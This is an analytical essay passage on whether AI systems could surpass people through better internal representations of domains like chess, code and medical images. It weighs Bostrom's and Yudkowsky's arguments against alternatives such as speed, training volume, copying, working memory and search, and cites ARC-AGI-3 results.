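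Yudkowsky holds that the main job of a sense is to recognise the same thing when its appearance changes. A chess pawn, for example, still looks like the same pawn when someone tilts it. Human colour vision seems to serve this purpose too. Daylight varies in only three independent ways, so people's three colour channels are enough to see a surface as the same colour at noon and at sunset. They are too few to tell all natural surfaces apart, because the colours of those surfaces vary in five to seven independent ways.

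His test for a sense for code uses the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...), in which each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two. One program finds the tenth number by computing the ninth and the eighth, each in the same way, until it reaches the first two numbers. Without storing any results, it makes 109 function calls. Another program starts with 1 and 1 and performs eight additions. Both return 55. The programs look different and do very different amounts of work, but a mind with a sense for code would perceive them as one algorithm seen from two angles.

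Yudkowsky warned that a sense for code that handled every possible program equally well would probably be a design error, because human vision works only on the kinds of image the world tends to produce. Computability theory supports this warning, since no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same thing. A sense for code would have to rely on regularities in the programs it usually encountered, and might do badly on unusual ones, as chess masters do on random boards.

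Together, the two proposals suggest this argument:

1. People have built-in representations for only a few domains.
2. Training gives them only partial substitutes in other domains.
3. An AI could have full representations of those domains.
4. These would bring abilities that greater speed alone would not.

Bostrom doesn't mention training in the passage, but his argument depends on training giving people only partial substitutes for native representations. If practice could give people full representations, they wouldn't have to rely on clunky cognition. Yudkowsky had at least raised the issue in a 2000 email, *What is a codic cortex?*, where he listed the question "Does Kasparov have a sensory modality for chess?"

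### How well the argument holds

Even face and speech perception are not entirely built in. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) reports that infants can tell individual monkeys' faces apart at six months but have specialised in human faces by nine months. Between six and twelve months, infants also get better at hearing the sounds of their own language and worse at hearing those of others. Still, nearly everyone acquires these abilities early and without lessons, which is true in only a few domains.

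The claim that training supplies only partial substitutes for native representations fits the adult skills researchers have measured, such as chess and radiology. But a chess master who takes in most of a board in one second is not using clunky general-purpose cognition, and reading comes close to a full native representation. Yudkowsky himself cited a suggestion, much like Gauthier's, that the brain's face system also serves other visual expertise. If so, people have some built-in means of making new representations, at least for things they can see.

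In some fields, people may lack good representations because the field is hard to learn. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala connects quality superintelligence with research on experts, whose skill he attributes to having the right mental representations. He reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 list, in which weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers perform badly. Weather forecasting meets Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, a regular environment and prompt feedback. Business strategy, one of Bostrom's examples, looks more like stockbroking. A machine would face the same poor feedback there, unless it could simulate the outcomes or learn from the records of many companies.

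Some evidence suggests that machines can have better representations than people. Networks could tell a patient's sex from the retina when eye doctors could not. But even after training on millions of games, the best chess networks probably play worse without search than the best grandmasters, so extensive training doesn't guarantee that a machine can recognize everything immediately. Researchers could apply Yudkowsky's test directly to code by checking whether a network's internal activity is more similar for two versions of one algorithm than for two programs that look alike but do different things.

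In principle, speed can make up for worse representations, because a person with enough paper and time could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. Bostrom's claim is that better representations do something speed can't do in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on his book, likewise describes quality as the ability to do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice.

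Chess shows why the practical difference can be large. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking one half-move further (one move by one player) multiplies the number of positions by 30. Suppose a player thought a million times faster. At that speed, by Bostrom's reckoning, a mind could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Even so, a player who considered every move would see only about four half-moves further, since

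30⁴ = 810,000

A player who could recognise the three moves worth considering would see about 12 half-moves further, since

3¹² = 531,441

Real chess programs can safely skip many moves, so the actual contrast is smaller. The example still shows that good representations make speed more valuable. It doesn't show that the machine's representations must be better than a person's, because a grandmaster's intuition running a million times faster would also be extremely strong.

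### Representations that nobody designed

Yudkowsky expected programmers to design an AI's senses. For an early system he suggested, in order of difficulty, senses for billiard balls, a 100-by-100 Go board, and code. He thought neural networks were useful tools that could be trained on many problems, but that AI's central mistake had been hoping to get intelligence from a single method.

Recent systems have come much closer to the approach he distrusted. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) points out that today's networks start with virtually no information about their tasks and acquire their abilities through training. He argues that systems for language, images and games all learn in essentially the same way, by gradually correcting their errors. They differ in how designers obtain the feedback. People can label pictures of cats, a language model can take the correct next word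 from the text itself, and AlphaZero produces its own feedback by playing against itself.

Rothschild stresses that the success of these networks also depends on their particular architectures. The chess network that Monroe and colleagues built, for example, played better because its design suited the board, but its designers did not have to specify what a pinned knight or a weak king looks like.

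If a general network can develop its own representations from examples and feedback, it is easier to believe that an AI could have a full representation of code or engineering, because nobody has to work out the right features first. This also weakens the idea that people fall short because evolution gave them too few specialised mechanisms. They may instead lack enough examples, feedback or time.

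A different version of the argument still holds, in which the machine's advantage is spare capacity that remains easy to train. Developers can give a large new network to a single domain at any time, while an adult's cortex is already in use and changes slowly. Bostrom also notes that much of the brain's architecture is fixed from birth. Evidence that adults can still learn absolute pitch suggests that the human disadvantage is one of degree.

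### Other explanations of the machines' lead

A machine could also outperform people without representing the domain any better. The table lists five ways this could happen and, for each, a result that would favour it.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Speed | People catch up when they have much more time |
| Number of examples | The lead disappears when both learn from equally many examples |
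| Copying | One copy is no better than a good expert, but thousands are available |
| Working memory | People catch up when notes or diagrams hold the parts for them |
| Search | The lead disappears when the machine has to answer at once |

Speed is the most obvious difference between an AI and a person. Bostrom estimates that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. He infers that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps. Extra time would help people with problems they already know how to work through, but it probably would not have helped the untrained ophthalmologists tell male from female eyes.

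The number of examples matters more in chess. A person who played five games a day would need nearly 550 years to play a million games, and AlphaZero trained on millions. Dupoux and colleagues call learning by trial and error notoriously inefficient in its use of examples, and say it is easiest in games such as chess, where a player has few possible actions and can easily keep track of the position. AlphaZero's success is therefore weak evidence about domains where each attempt is slow or expensive.

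The difference in the number of examples also affects what counts as quality. Sotala proposes measuring intelligence by how well a system learns to choose effective actions from small amounts of data. By that standard, beating grandmasters after a thousand times as many games does not show that a program is more intelligent than they are, though it may have the better representation of chess.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would invent a new category of images, train people and networks on the same labelled examples, and measure d′ as the number of examples grew. Because they designed the images, they could also calculate the best possible d′. If the networks did better than people after the same number of examples, they would be better learners. If they passed people only after many thousands of examples, the number of examples would be the likelier explanation.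 The clearest sign of a human limit would be people levelling off well below the best possible d′ while the networks reached it. The comparison would still have to allow for people's years of ordinary seeing.

Machines already have the advantage that they can be copied. If 1,000 radiologists have each read 10,000 X-rays, together they have seen ten million, but each has learned directly from only 10,000. One network could train on all ten million, and its owners could then copy it as often as they liked. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that regularly pool whatever any of them has learned, though he notes that this works only if they store knowledge in the same format. A network doesn't need a special kind of representation to be copied, but training on the pooled examples could give it a better one.

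Working memory is the hardest of the five to separate from the original argument. Bostrom suggests that a machine that could hold more than a few chunks in working memory might intuitively grasp relationships that people can handle only by slow calculation. A system that could relate ten variables at once would have a representation that people lack, even without a specialised mechanism for the domain.

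Search explains most of AI's lead in chess, where networks play far worse without it. But it can't explain the results with retinas or mammograms, because those networks judge an image without searching through moves. The case for better machine representations is strongest for these images, and the main rival explanation is the number of training examples.

### Learning from few examples

One can also argue that the comparison favours people, who learn from few examples and can start on almost any subject. Undergraduates learned to spot diseased skin at a glance from a few hundred trials, while Rothschild notes that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters. Dupoux and colleagues observe that children choose what to attend to and switch between exploring, imitating and following instructions. But AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, and engineers have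 to retrain them when conditions change. On this view, people have a general-purpose cognition that a collection of specialised senses would lack.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a relevant test designed by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The player enters an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions and has to learn by acting how it works and what the goal is. The score depends on how efficiently a system acts compared with people, not just on the share of environments it solves. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

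In March, the test was strong evidence that people were much better than machines at learning something new. Six months later the gap was far smaller, and it is hard to argue that machines cannot, in principle, learn this way.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on another harness the same day, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The second harness used features designed by OpenAI to manage the information the model keeps available as it works. The foundation treats the standard score as the fair comparison between models, but the difference between the two scores suggests that a good part of the model's shortfall lay in something like working memory.

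ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system adapts after training, but doesn't count the enormous amount of training data. It also doesn't test whether the system keeps what it has learned. A person who has worked out a new game will usually remember it the next day, while a model whose connections stay fixed after training needs an outside record or further training to do so. In this sense, Dupoux and colleagues' criticism still applies.

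The rise in scores also matters for Bostrom's argument, because GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model. Bostrom contrasted specialised machinery with the clunky general-purpose cognition that people have to use. If machines' general-purpose cognition keeps improving, it could give them an advantage even in domains where they have no specialised representation.
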